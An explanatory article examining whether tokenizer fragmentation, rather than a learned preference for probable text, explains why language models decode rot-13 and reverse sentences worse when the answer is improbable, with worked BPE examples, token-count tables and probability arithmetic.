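# Tokenization as a Confound When Language Models Must Produce Improbable Text

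## Output probability, tokenizers and how they are confounded

Large language models do worse at some mechanical tasks when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text. The best-known case is decoding a shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Rot-13, the most common one online, moves each letter thirteen places, so "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to decode sentences written in rot-13. Its accuracy was 51% when the original was an ordinary sentence from a news site and 13% when it was a jumble of English words. The decoding rule is the same in both cases and doesn't depend on whether the result makes sense.

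McCoy and colleagues attribute the gap to training, which gives a model a tendency to produce common text. But the tokenizer, a separate program that cuts text into pieces before the model receives it, also tends to cut unusual text into more and stranger pieces. A model might therefore fail on an improbable answer because the answer is improbable, because the pieces are awkward, or for both reasons. A better tokenizer would fix only the second problem.

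### Tokens and next-token prediction

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped ...* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the cipher study, gives the example "I wrote a", after which a model should assign a high probability to "letter" or "book" and a low one to "waffle" or "the". To produce a longer text, the software picks one continuation, adds it to the input and runs the model again. During training, developers run the model over a vast amount of text, mostly from the internet, and after each prediction they adjust its internal numbers to make the actual continuation more probable. Most of a model's skill at rot-13 presumably comes from this training, because people post rot-13 online, for instance to hide hints from other puzzle solvers.

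Language models predict text in tokens. A token is a piece of text that a model reads or writes as one unit, ranging from one byte (enough to store one unaccented letter) to a whole word or more. A tokenizer is the fixed procedure that cuts text into tokens from a set list, the vocabulary. The vocabulary of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has about 50,000 entries. The model receives text as a sequence of entry numbers, with no letters. Nearly all tokenizers keep each token inside a single word. Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025) questioned that convention because expressions such as "by the way" work as one unit, and they built SuperBPE, a tokenizer whose tokens can span several words.

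Most strings can be split into tokens in many ways. "Bridge" could be one token, "br" followed by "idge", or six single letters, as long as the vocabulary contains all those pieces. The split that the tokenizer produces by default is called the canonical tokenization. Retokenization means giving a model the same string split into different tokens from its vocabulary. The canonical split has little to do with grammar. In *bpe blues*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that GPT-2's tokenizer has no special treatment for capitals, spaces or the parts of English words, and handles English rather oddly as a result. Fragmentation occurs when a tokenizer splits a string into more tokens than common text of the same length. A byte-level model avoids these issues because it reads and writes bytes or characters and has no fixed subword vocabulary.

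### Output probability, input probability and task frequency

Output probability is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text, regardless of the task. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" has a fairly high output probability, and "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" has a very low one. Researchers usually estimate it with a language model, and McCoy and colleagues used GPT-2. In a deterministic task, a rule fixes a single right answer. The output-probability effect is that models do such tasks more accurately when the right answer is more probable text. McCoy and colleagues also found this effect outside ciphers. When GPT-4 had to put the words of a reversed sentence back in order, its accuracy was 97% for probable sentences and 53% for improbable ones.

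Input probability is the probability of the text the model receives. In a decoding task, the input is gibberish whatever the original sentence was, and McCoy and colleagues checked that their probable and improbable sentences had ciphertexts of similar probability. In an encoding task, the input is the English sentence. GPT-4 encoded 21% of the probable sentences correctly and 11% of the improbable ones, while GPT-3.5, its predecessor, showed no significant difference. Input probability made little or no difference in most of the tasks in the 2024 article.

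Task frequency is how often examples of a task appear in ordinary text. Shifting letters by twelve places (rot-12) is no harder than shifting them by thirteen (rot-13), but rot-13 is over 100 times more common online. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 50% or better on the three most common shifts (one, three and thirteen) and below 3% on every other. Task frequency cannot explain the drop from 51% to 13%, because both figures are for rot-13.

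In some tasks, the probability of the input and the probability of the output rise and fall together. One such task is to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, which leaves nearly all the text the same. GPT-4's accuracy on this task was 83% for probable sentences and 2% for improbable ones. McCoy and colleagues could not tell from their main statistical analysis which of the two probabilities was responsible, but after further experiments they concluded that it was most likely the output probability.

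### Why rarity affects both the tokenizer and the model

When a language model must produce improbable text, output probability and tokenization are confounded, meaning that they vary together and either could produce the same result. Both depend on how often strings occur in a corpus, a large collection of text. Tokenizer developers choose the vocabulary largely by frequency, so common strings get their own tokens and rare ones are split into several. The model then trains on broadly similar text and learns to assign high probability to strings that are common there. In almost any natural sample of words, the rare ones will therefore be both less probable and split into more tokens than the frequent ones.

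Probability and tokenization are less closely linked for sentences than for single words. Shuffling the words of a sentence makes it far less probable but leaves nearly all the token boundaries unchanged, because most tokens stay within a word. The shuffled sentence about the jungle of dogs, for example, contains no rare word. McCoy and colleagues relied on this weaker link, and they also chose replacement words with the same number of tokens as the originals. A tokenizer like SuperBPE would make the link stronger, since a stock phrase might be one token in its normal order and several after shuffling.

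Whether an experimenter should control for fragmentation depends on whether it is a confounder or a mediator for the question being asked. A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. If smokers drink more coffee, coffee drinkers will have more lung cancer even if coffee is harmless, so a study of coffee's effect on lung cancer has to hold smoking constant. A mediator is a step between the cause and the outcome. Smoking leaves tar in the lungs and the tar damages them, so a study of the total harm of smoking must not hold tar constant, because that would remove part of the harm.

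Suppose the cause under study is the rarity of the answer. Fragmentation is then a mediator: the string is rare, so the tokenizer splits it, and the split may lower accuracy. Now suppose the cause under study is the learned prior, the model's acquired tendency to produce text that is common in its training data. Rarity weakens the prior's support for an answer and also fragments the answer, so fragmentation can make the prior look responsible for errors that it did not cause. Strictly speaking rarity is the common cause here and fragmentation only carries its influence, but the remedy is the same as for a confounder, namely to hold fragmentation constant. (The picture gets messier if the split also changes the probability that the model gives to the answer, because fragmentation then acts partly through the prior.)

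An experiment with equal token counts therefore tests the learned prior. If the gap shrank under that control, rare answers would still be as much of a problem in ordinary use, because someone who asks a model to decode an unusual surname is affected by both the prior and the tokenizer.

### How a split could lower accuracy

A tokenizer artifact is a difference in performance that comes from how the tokenizer splits text and would vanish or change under another split. The cipher case has at least three candidate artifacts, which lead to different predictions.

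Fragmented input may be hard for a model to process. McCoy and colleagues note that a typo can break a familiar word into an unfamiliar sequence of tokens and lead a model to make mistakes, and ciphertext does something similar at every word. Fragmentation could explain the gap only if the ciphertext of improbable sentences were more fragmented than that of probable ones, which is possible in principle. In rot-13, "time" becomes "gvzr" and "emit", which has the same four letters, becomes "rzvg". McCoy and colleagues argue that a model will have had more practice with "gvzr", because "time" is the more common word and its enciphered form should appear more often online. The same difference in frequency could make "gvzr" more likely to enter the tokenizer's vocabulary, though rot-13 is probably too scarce in most corpora to produce many tokens of its own.

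A rare word may be hard to output because the tokenizer splits it into several tokens. Each token is another chance for error, and the model may seldom have produced that sequence before. This artifact tracks output probability more closely than the others, which makes it the strongest alternative explanation to the learned prior. It is also the hardest to separate from the prior, even in theory, because saying that a sequence has a low prior is nearly the same as saying that the model has seldom had to produce it.

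Tokenization also hides the letters inside tokens. Rot-13 operates on letters, and a model that receives "bridge" as a single number must have learned its six letters elsewhere. This would make every letter-by-letter task harder, but it would not obviously make improbable answers harder than probable ones. It might even do the reverse, because a common word is a single token, whereas a rare word is split into small fragments that make its letters easier to recover. Hidden letters and fragmentation may therefore have opposite effects on the difficulty of improbable answers, so "tokenization" is too coarse a term for the possible confound.

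### The learned prior and the tokenizer as rival explanations

McCoy and colleagues reached the learned prior by way of probability theory, before looking at any results. A model that continues a text well should find the output with the highest P(output | input), the probability of the output given the input. By Bayes' rule, this is the output that maximizes

P(input | output) × P(output).

The left-hand factor, the likelihood, measures how well a candidate answer fits the ciphertext. The right-hand factor is the prior, which here is the output probability. For a perfect decoder, the likelihood is zero for every candidate except the correct one, so the prior makes no difference. A trained network usually gives several candidates a nonzero likelihood, so the prior helps to choose among them.

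In one of GPT-4's actual errors, the correct answer was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". In rot-13, "chanted" is "punagrq" and "changed" is "punatrq", one letter apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's likelihood favours "chanted" by nine to one, but "changed" is twenty times as probable in that sentence. The product of the two ratios then favours "changed" by twenty to nine. When McCoy and colleagues planted implausible words of this sort in ordinary sentences, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both produced the plausible sentence more often than the correct one. Given a message with a shift of ten, a rare task for which the likelihood must have been close to useless, GPT-4 answered with "To be or not to be".

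McCoy and colleagues claim only that a network should behave as if it computed these two factors separately, not that it actually does. They argue that improbable text is harder for models to decode than probable text, but don't claim that decoding it is impossible. In their 2024 article, they add that any system that models text distributions would likely be sensitive to the probability of word sequences. The derivation doesn't involve tokens, so if it is right, a byte-level model should show the effect too.

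The argument that the tokenizer is to blame comes largely from people who watched models fail at spelling games. In April 2023 the essayist Gwern (2023) complained on Twitter that people kept testing models on tasks such as counting the letters in a random word and kept getting fooled by the tokenizer. He compared the model to someone who has read the Bible in translation and then has to give the length of a Hebrew word. The model "never sees the text encoded into individual letters", nor any dictionary from tokens to letters. Gwern also links to the 2023 cipher study in his *‘LM tokenization’ directory*, but without comment. In the tweets he argues that hidden letters make certain tasks hard, which explains why rot-13 should be hard for GPT-4 in general. Explaining why it is harder still for improbable sentences requires a further claim about how the tokenizer fragments text, which Gwern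 does not make in the tweets.

"Never" is also too strong if taken literally. GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of the 1,000 single-token words that McCoy and colleagues tested. *The “spelling miracle”*, a post about GPT-3, quotes a similar finding from research on image generators that sufficiently large models with no direct view of characters can still infer robust spelling information from web text, but smaller ones lack it. However, spelling a word on request is easier than using its letters in the middle of another task. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge in their preprint that spelling may be "less readily accessible" to GPT models than to models that take characters as input, and they name rot-13 decoding as a task that would suffer.

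That concession suggests how both explanations could be true. In the Bayesian account, the prior matters only to the extent that the likelihood is noisy, and hidden letters are a plausible source of noise. If every letter were visible to the model, the likelihood might favour "chanted" by a thousand to one, which would outweigh a prior of twenty to one against it. If so, the tokenizer could enlarge the output-probability effect even if it split probable and improbable answers in the same way, and matching their token counts would not remove that contribution.

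## How rare words, reversed text, numbers and ciphertext are split

Most large language models get their tokens from byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a data compression method. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes it as a loop. Developers start with a vocabulary of single characters and a large corpus. They count every pair of neighbouring tokens, add the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and replace the pair with it throughout the corpus. They repeat this until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. In practice the starting vocabulary is the 256 possible bytes, so the finished tokenizer can represent any text, including scripts and emoji absent from the corpus.

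### Byte-pair encoding on a toy corpus

Suppose the corpus consists of "here" six times, "there" four times, "her" three times and "he" twice. At first each letter is a token. The pair h + e occurs fifteen times, once in every word, and no other pair is as frequent, so "he" becomes the first new token. Four rounds give these merges, with each count taken after the previous merge:

| Round | Merge | Count | "there" after the merge |
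|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h + e → he | 15 | t, he, r, e |
| 2 | he + r → her | 13 | t, her, e |
| 3 | her + e → here | 10 | t, here |
| 4 | t + here → there | 4 | there |

The tokenizer encodes new text by applying the merges in the order in which it learned them. The word "there" is now one token. In its reversal, "ereht", the "h" is not followed by an "e", so the first merge does not apply. The other merges all build on the first, so they do not apply either, and "ereht" stays at five tokens. The rot-13 form of "there", "gurer", also takes five tokens. The letters "g" and "u" do not occur in the toy corpus, but a vocabulary that starts from bytes includes them. Either change raises the word from 0.2 tokens per character to 1 without changing its length.

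A string can get a compact split without occurring in the corpus. Lowercase "where" never occurs in the toy corpus, yet it takes only two tokens, "w" and "here". Real tokenizers treat many rare words the same way. According to the readme of *tiktoken 0.14.0*, OpenAI's tokenizer library, BPE will often split "encoding" into "encod" and "ing", because "ing" is so common in English. Conversely, a frequent string may have no token of its own. The toy corpus contains "er" thirteen times, as often as "her", but the first merge had already joined the "e" to the "h". A real vocabulary has room for most short combinations, so "gurer" would probably take fewer than five tokens in practice. How finely a string is split therefore depends on how common its parts are, and only loosely on how common the whole string is.

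Because frequent pairs merge first, a token's number in the vocabulary is a rough frequency rank. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) gives examples from GPT-2. The token for "the" with a space before it is number 262, among the first merges after the 256 bytes, and "Tokenization" is split into tokens 30,642 and 1,634. Singh and Strouse had no access to the training data of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they used this ordering as a proxy for how often each token occurred in it.

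Before merging, real tokenizers use a fixed pattern to cut the text into word-like pieces, as the code in *Lossless Tokenizer via Byte-level BPE with Tiktoken* (2023) shows. The merges then run inside each piece, so tokens don't span two words. A space usually goes with the word after it, so "the" at the start of a text and "the" in the middle of a sentence are different tokens.

### Splits measured in real tokenizers

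GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share a tokenizer, cl100k_base. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) shows that it splits "tiktoken is great!" into "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". The coined name takes three tokens and each of the two common words takes one. McCoy and colleagues used the same tokenizer to find seven-letter words of exactly two tokens for a task in which GPT-4 had to form acronyms. For longer texts, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, counted tokens with the tokenizer of GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024). They enciphered a passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech by shifting each letter three places.

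| Text | Tokenizer | Characters | Tokens | Tokens per character | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " great" (common word, with its space) | GPT-4 | 6 | 1 | 0.17 | OpenAI |
| "manatee" (uncommon word) | GPT-4 | 7 | 2 | 0.29 | McCoy and colleagues |
| "tiktoken" (name) | GPT-4 | 8 | 3 | 0.38 | OpenAI |
| "STOPPED" (common word in capitals) | GPT-4 | 7 | 2 | 0.29 | McCoy and colleagues |
| Speech in English | GPT-4o | 613 | 128 | 0.21 | Zychlinski and Kainan |
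| Same speech, shift of three | GPT-4o | 613 | 294 | 0.48 | Zychlinski and Kainan |
| Prompts written backwards, letter by letter | GPT-4o | various | various | nearly always above 0.34 | Zychlinski and Kainan |

McCoy and colleagues chose "manatee" and "STOPPED" because they had two tokens, so these rows don't show how many tokens such words usually have. Of the seven-letter words in a pronouncing dictionary, 8,920 qualified in lower case, with exactly two tokens, but only 2,303 qualified in capitals. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to differences in tokenization. Presumably most of the missing words have three or more tokens when capitalized. A capital letter is a different byte from its lower-case form, so the merges that build "stopped" don't apply to "STOPPED", and text in capitals is too rare to produce many merges of its own. In the toy vocabulary, "THERE" would be five tokens.

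The enciphered speech takes 2.3 times as many tokens as the original, and encoding also increases the token count for other texts and tokenizers. Zychlinski and Kainan collected about 20,000 English prompts, encoded each in five ways (including the shift of three and writing the text backwards), and ran everything through the tokenizers of GPT-4o, Qwen 3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The average number of characters per token that best separated plain text from encoded text ranged from 2.69 (Qwen 3) to 2.92 (GPT-4o). With this threshold alone, they could tell enciphered prompts from plain ones with at least 99.4% accuracy for all four tokenizers.

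Rot-13 should fragment text to a similar degree, because it also replaces each letter with a fixed other letter. It produces its own coincidences, though, such as when "So be it" becomes "fb or vg" and "be" turns into the common English word "or". These coincidences don't depend on how probable the original sentence was, which is one reason to expect only a loose relation between a sentence's output probability and the fragmentation of its ciphertext. Word length probably matters more, since long words have more letters to split and rare words tend to be long.

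In a decoding task, the model reads heavily fragmented text and writes text with ordinary splits. For the speech, it would read 294 tokens and write 128, and their boundaries would seldom fall in the same places. In an encoding task, it would have to write the 294 tokens. GPT-4 was much worse at encoding probable sentences than at decoding them. The tokenization and probability explanations both predict this, because ciphertext is fragmented and is also very improbable as text.

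Text in non-Latin scripts can take even more tokens per character, because one character may occupy several bytes. Zychlinski and Kainan mention a three-character Chinese greeting that GPT-2's tokenizer splits into six tokens.

### Reversed letters and reversed words

"Reversal" can mean two tasks with opposite effects on tokens. One is reversing the letters of a word, which destroys nearly all the familiar sequences in it, as when "there" becomes "ereht". Zychlinski and Kainan's backwards prompts had their letters reversed, and characters per token distinguished them from plain English with 99.1% to 99.7% accuracy, depending on the tokenizer.

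Reversing the order of the words leaves each word intact. In one example from McCoy and colleagues, GPT-4 had to turn "paintings. the with pleased totally not was he True," back into "True, he was not totally pleased with the paintings." Capitals and punctuation moved with the words, so seven of the nine words keep the same form, including the space in front. Only "paintings", which loses its space, and "True", which gains one, can become different tokens.

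That change occasionally affects the number of tokens too. In his lecture *Let's build the GPT Tokenizer*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy shows that GPT-2's tokenizer splits "egg" into two tokens when it stands alone but treats it differently after a space, as in "I have an egg". If McCoy and colleagues had corrected the capitals after reversing a sentence, so that it began with "Paintings" and ended with "true", they would have changed the tokens a little more. Reversing the letters changes the tokens far more than any of this.

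Karpathy and Turgutlu blame tokenization for language models' failures at tasks such as reversing a string. This explanation is plausible for reversing letters, since the model has to split tokens and then read or write unfamiliar fragments. It is much less plausible for reversing the order of words, because GPT-4 still did far worse on improbable sentences even though it didn't have to split any words. McCoy and colleagues made those sentences improbable by shuffling their words but left the first and last words in place, so the shuffling only rearranged the tokens.

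### Numbers

Ordinary BPE splits numbers irregularly. In GPT-2's tokenizer, 127 is one token, while 677 and 804 are two each. Singh and Strouse mapped all the three-digit strings in GPT-3's vocabulary and found that nearly every multiple of ten had its own token, but otherwise saw no clear structure. For example, 710 may have a token while 711 has none. Round numbers are common in writing, so they are both more probable and less fragmented than their neighbours, which is the same confound as with words.

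Many developers have since imposed a rule on numbers. Singh and Strouse compare several schemes, which treat a seven-digit number as follows:

| Scheme | Tokens for 8302080 | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BPE | depends on the vocabulary | GPT-3, Claude 2.1, OLMo |
| Single digits | 8, 3, 0, 2, 0, 8, 0 | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral |
| Groups of up to three, from the left | 830, 208, 0 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |
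| Groups of up to three, from the right | 8, 302, 080 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, if the user types commas |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group digits from the left by default. Adding commas to a number makes them group from the right, because no token in their vocabulary contains both a digit and a comma.

The direction of grouping matters when numbers of different lengths have to line up. The sum of 8302080 and 3529456 is 11831536. Grouped from the left, the three numbers are 830, 208, 0; 352, 945, 6; and 118, 315, 36. The last token covers one decimal place in the numbers being added but two in the answer, and the earlier tokens are misaligned too. Grouped from the right, the numbers are 8, 302, 080; 3, 529, 456; and 11, 831, 536, so each token covers the same decimal places in all three, as in column addition. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 added more accurately with this grouping.

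In another of McCoy and colleagues' tasks, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to count the letters or words in a list of 1 to 100 items. Both models were more accurate when the right answer was a number that is common in text, such as 100, than when it was a rarer one, such as 83. According to Singh and Strouse, cl100k_base has a token for every string of one, two or three digits, so each possible answer is a single token. GPT-4's higher accuracy on common numbers therefore cannot be caused by rare numbers being split into more tokens.

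That argument would need rechecking for a model with a different tokenizer. Ordinary BPE might well split a rare number but keep a common one whole. If each digit is its own token, the token count depends only on the number's length, so 80 and 83 would both take two tokens, and 100, though common, would take three.

### Undertrained tokens

A low token count can also make a string look more familiar to the model than it is. An undertrained token is in the model's vocabulary but almost never appeared in its training data. This can happen when developers build the vocabulary from one corpus and train the model on another. A string that is common in the first corpus but nearly absent from the second gets its own token, and the model has almost no chance to learn about it.

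Singh and Strouse cite 2023 work by Rumbelow and mwatkins, who found many tokens of this kind and reported that they led to highly unpredictable and often comical output. The best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp". Karpathy and Turgutlu recall that earlier versions of GPT went off on completely unrelated tangents when asked about it. It has seventeen letters but is a single token, or about 0.06 tokens per character. By that measure it would be among the most ordinary strings in English. The problem did not end with the early GPT models. The *'LM tokenization' directory* lists newer work on such tokens, including a 2024 paper by Land and Bartolo on detecting them automatically and a 2025 post by Henry on anomalous tokens in DeepSeek-V3.

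Merging can also leave a token undertrained even if the two corpora are identical. After the four merges in the toy example, the whole corpus consists of the tokens "he", "her", "here" and "there". The single letters are still in the vocabulary but no longer occur as separate tokens, so a model trained on that corpus would have had no practice with any of the five tokens in "ereht". Real corpora contain many initials, abbreviations and typos, so single letters do occur, but some of the pieces left over from merging may be rare. A fragmented string can be hard because it has many tokens or because the individual tokens are unfamiliar.

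Two strings with the same number of tokens can also differ greatly in how unusual the combination is. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes seven-letter test items made by joining a three-letter token to a four-letter token from GPT-4's vocabulary. Every item has two tokens, like "manatee", though most strings made this way would be nonsense. Strings with matched token counts may still differ in how often each token appeared in the model's training data, and how often the tokens appeared in that order.

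### Tokenizers since 2023

Vocabularies have grown well beyond GPT-2's 50,000 or so entries. According to a marketing blog, *reverse engineering the gpt 5 tokenizer aeo geo*, GPT-4's vocabulary had 100,277 entries, GPT-4o's has about 200,000, and GPT-5 uses the same vocabulary as GPT-4o. Zychlinski and Kainan also give about 200,000 for GPT-4o, and they report about 128,000 for Llama 3.2, 151,000 for Qwen 3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3.

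In *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) built BPE tokenizers with between 256 and about a million entries and found that larger vocabularies needed fewer tokens per byte of English web text. Common words were already single tokens in 2023, so most of the saving on individual words must come from less common ones. This should narrow the difference in token counts between common and rare words, which is one part of the confound. A larger vocabulary helps much less with ciphertext, which is still too rare to produce many merges. With a vocabulary of 200,000, the enciphered speech took 2.3 times as many tokens as the English one.

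Rules for splitting numbers have changed too, but models still differ. Comments in the code of a third-party library, *tiktoken 3.5.1*, indicate that Llama 3 and the third version of Mistral's tokenizer use the same splitting pattern as cl100k_base, which allows groups of up to three digits. Earlier Llama and Mistral models split numbers into single digits. Qwen2 also uses the cl100k_base pattern, except that it splits numbers into single digits.

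Wide adoption of SuperBPE would blur the distinction between reversing letters and reversing words, because changing the word order could break up its multi-word tokens. SuperBPE works like ordinary BPE until the vocabulary reaches a set size, then also allows merges across word boundaries. In the version that Schaeffer and Koyejo examined, this second stage adds the last 20,000 of 200,000 entries.

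These changes limit reuse of the 2023 test materials. McCoy and colleagues matched their sentences and words for token count under cl100k_base, and they say a model with a different tokenizer would need new datasets. A word that took two tokens in GPT-4 may take one in GPT-4o, so two word lists matched for the older model may not be matched for the newer one.

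## How token splits change the probability of an answer

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, so to measure the output probability of an answer, a researcher has to split the text into tokens and combine the model's probabilities for them. The tokenizer can therefore distort this measurement as well as affect the model's accuracy.

### The probability of a string

Suppose the tokenizer splits an answer into the tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ. The probability of that sequence is

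P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on everything before that token, including the prompt. If a model assigns "encod" a probability of 0.001 and then "ing" a probability of 0.6 (both numbers are invented), the probability of "encoding" is 0.0006.

A model could in principle write the same word with a different split, so the full probability of a string is a sum over all its tokenizations:

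P(string) = Σ P(tokenization), over every token sequence that spells the string.

Researchers nearly always use the product for the canonical tokenization instead of the sum, because the sum has far too many terms to compute directly. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count 52 tokenizations of the word "Tokens" in the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2, and more than 10²⁶⁷ for the abstract of their paper. They also prove that finding the most probable tokenization is NP-complete and that computing the sum is #P-hard. Roughly, a fast method that always worked for either problem would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. The proofs use an artificial model whose token probabilities encode a logic puzzle, so they don't rule out good approximations for ordinary text.

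Adding the probabilities of a text's other splits to that of the canonical split usually makes almost no difference. Llama 2 puts 99.6% of the probability of "Tokens" on the canonical split and the rest on the other 51 splits. Geh and colleagues also lengthened an English sentence word by word and searched for a split more probable than the canonical one in three small models (Gemma-2B, Llama2-7B and Mamba-130M). They never found one, although the search hit its one-hour limit as the sentence grew. For longer texts, they estimated the total probability by sampling tokenizations, and no estimate was meaningfully higher than the canonical probability.

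This is because developers normally train a model only on canonical splits. Phan, Havasi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* that a perfectly trained model would give zero probability to any token sequence that its tokenizer never produces. Real models come close to this for ordinary words but not for all rare ones. Gemma's tokenizer splits " tongueless" into " tong", "uel" and "ess", which gets 47% of the string's probability, while the more sensible " tongue" and "less" gets 52%. For "Hypnopaturist", an invented word, the canonical split gets only 0.04%, so using the canonical split alone would underestimate the word's probability by a factor of 2,500.

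Geh and colleagues found these words among non-canonical sequences that the models had generated, so they are not typical. Most such sequences were code or text in other languages. The error still matters for a study of output probability, because it makes some rare words look even less probable than they are under the model.

The same researchers found that non-canonical splits can slightly improve multiple-choice scores. When they ranked the answers to each question by an estimated sum instead of the canonical product, accuracy changed by between −0.8 and +5.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the test. The largest gain took Mamba from 16.6% to 22.3% on OpenBookQA, where guessing among the four options would score 25%. The gains also appeared with too few samples to estimate the sum accurately. These gains suggest that a model retains some information about unusual splits, but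 they are not a reason to replace the canonical product as a measure of probability.

### The tokenizer as a prior

A tokenizer makes some strings more probable than others before the model has learned anything. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, all equally likely at every step, gives a one-token word a probability of 10⁻⁵ and a five-token string a probability of 10⁻²⁵. If the toy vocabulary of the previous section were enlarged to that size, the word could be "there" and the string "ereht". An untrained byte-level model would give both the same probability, 1/256⁵ or about 10⁻¹², because both are five bytes long.

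The factor of 10²⁰ between the probabilities of the two strings comes from the corpus developers used to build the vocabulary, so the tokenizer acts as a Bayesian prior.

Schaeffer and Koyejo measured this head start on real text in bits per byte, the number of bits that a model needs to encode each byte. Each bit fewer in the encoding of a text doubles the text's probability. An untrained byte-level model needs 8 bits per byte for any text, while an untrained model with a BPE vocabulary of about 24,000 entries needs only 3.24 for English web text. A larger vocabulary reduces the number of tokens but makes each token less probable. Past 24,000 entries the second effect is larger, and the number of bits per byte rises to 3.93 at about a million entries. The vocabulary size that needs the fewest bits ranges from 504 entries for Hindi to about 117,000 for Russian.

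The head start comes from using data to choose the tokens, not from grouping bytes. Schaeffer and Koyejo note that an untrained model stays at exactly 8 bits per byte if its tokenizer cuts text into fixed-length blocks and has every possible block in its vocabulary.

The same arithmetic applies to the enciphered speech that Zychlinski and Kainan measured. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 200,000 assigns about 17.6 bits to each token, which comes to 3.7 bits per character for the English version and 8.4 for the enciphered one. An untrained byte-level model would assign about 8 bits per character to both, so the tokenizer makes the English much more probable and the ciphertext slightly less probable.

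An untrained model gives equal probability to any two texts with the same number of tokens, so it gives a sentence the same probability as its words in random order. Training therefore accounts for almost all of the difference in probability between "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" and a jumble of similar words.

Training also reduces the initial advantage of words that are a single token, but some of it remains. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* that, in small models, a word's characters are up to 17 times as probable when the word is one token instead of two. In models with 850 million parameters, they are about 2.7 times as probable.

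A change in an answer's probability doesn't always change whether a model gets the question right. For multiple-choice questions, Schaeffer and Koyejo divide the bits for the correct answer into those needed to give one of the listed options and those needed to pick the right one. Across 49 trained models, changing the tokenizer mostly affected the first part, which doesn't affect accuracy. This result is less reassuring for ciphers, which have no list of options, so the right answer competes with every other text the model could write.

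### Errors that accumulate over tokens

Splitting an answer into more tokens could lower accuracy even in a model with no preference for common text. Suppose a model writes each token correctly 98% of the time, provided that all the earlier ones were right. An answer of n tokens is then fully correct with probability 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% for 10 tokens and 60% for 25. If the improbable answers in a test had 25 tokens and the probable ones had 10, an experimenter could easily mistake the resulting gap in accuracy for an effect of output probability.

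Using 98% for every token is a simplification. The last fragment of a split word is often easy to predict from the earlier ones, as "ing" is after "encod", so 25 fragment tokens may be easier to produce than the formula implies. They could also be harder if some of the fragments are undertrained.

The formula still shows how much fragmentation a given gap in accuracy would require. If accuracy per token is constant, the ratio of the two answers' lengths in tokens must equal the ratio of the logarithms of their accuracies. GPT-4's accuracy on rot-13 drops from 51% to 13%, and ln 0.13 / ln 0.51 is about 3, so the improbable sentences would need three times as many tokens as the probable ones. Its accuracy on reversed sentences drops from 97% to 53%, which would require about 21 times as many. Shuffling a sentence barely changes its number of tokens, so extra tokens alone cannot produce either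 gap. The model would have to be less accurate on each token, which the formula does not explain.

Extra tokens are a more plausible explanation for why GPT-4 encodes less accurately than it decodes. If its 51% decoding accuracy reflects a constant error rate per token, an answer with 2.3 times as many tokens, like the enciphered speech, should be right 0.51^2.3 of the time, or 21%. GPT-4's actual accuracy at encoding the probable sentences is also 21%. The match is probably partly luck, because the 2.3 ratio comes from one speech, a different shift and GPT-4o's tokenizer. The learned prior also predicts lower accuracy at encoding than at decoding.

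### Errors that follow the prior

The learned prior can cause errors without any difference in token count. "Owl" and "own" are a pair like "chanted" and "changed", since their rot-13 forms, "bjy" and "bja", differ in one letter. Suppose a sentence ends with "a bridge of their owl", the model's reading of the ciphertext favours "owl" by 20 to 1, and its prior favours "own" by 100 to 1. The odds are then

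(1/20) × (100/1) = 5 to 1 in favour of "own".

McCoy and colleagues ran GPT-4 at a temperature of zero, which means the software takes the most probable token at each step. At these odds, a model run that way would write "own" every time, despite strong evidence for "owl". It would write "owl" only if the evidence favored that word by more than 100 to 1. If the sentence had ended with "own", the evidence and the prior would have agreed, and much weaker evidence would have been enough. A model can therefore apply the same rule equally well to both sentences and still score worse on the improbable one.

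Tokenization can affect the prior in this calculation as well as the evidence, because splitting a rare word may lower its probability. Suppose the evidence favours a rare word by 20 to 1, and the prior would favour a common competitor by 10 to 1 if both words were single tokens. The model would then write the rare word. If the tokenizer splits the rare word in two and its probability falls by a factor of 2.7, the figure from Lesci and colleagues, the prior favours the competitor by 27 to 1 and the model makes an error. If the prior had favoured the competitor by 100 to 1 before the split, the model would have been wrong anyway. A penalty of this size therefore changes the answer only in fairly close cases, and it may be smaller in a model as large as GPT-4.

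### What the errors should look like

Both accounts predict more errors on improbable answers, so accuracy alone does little to distinguish them. They differ more in which wrong answers they predict.

| | Errors accumulate over tokens | The learned prior overrides the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What replaces the right text | Any slip, including non-words and missing pieces | Text that is more probable in context |
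| "Own" and "owl", if each is one token | Each replaces the other about equally often | "Own" replaces "owl" far more often than the reverse |
| Where errors occur | In words with many tokens, even predictable ones | At words that are unlikely in context, even single-token ones |
| A cipher that the model barely knows | Garbled text | Fluent text with little relation to the input |

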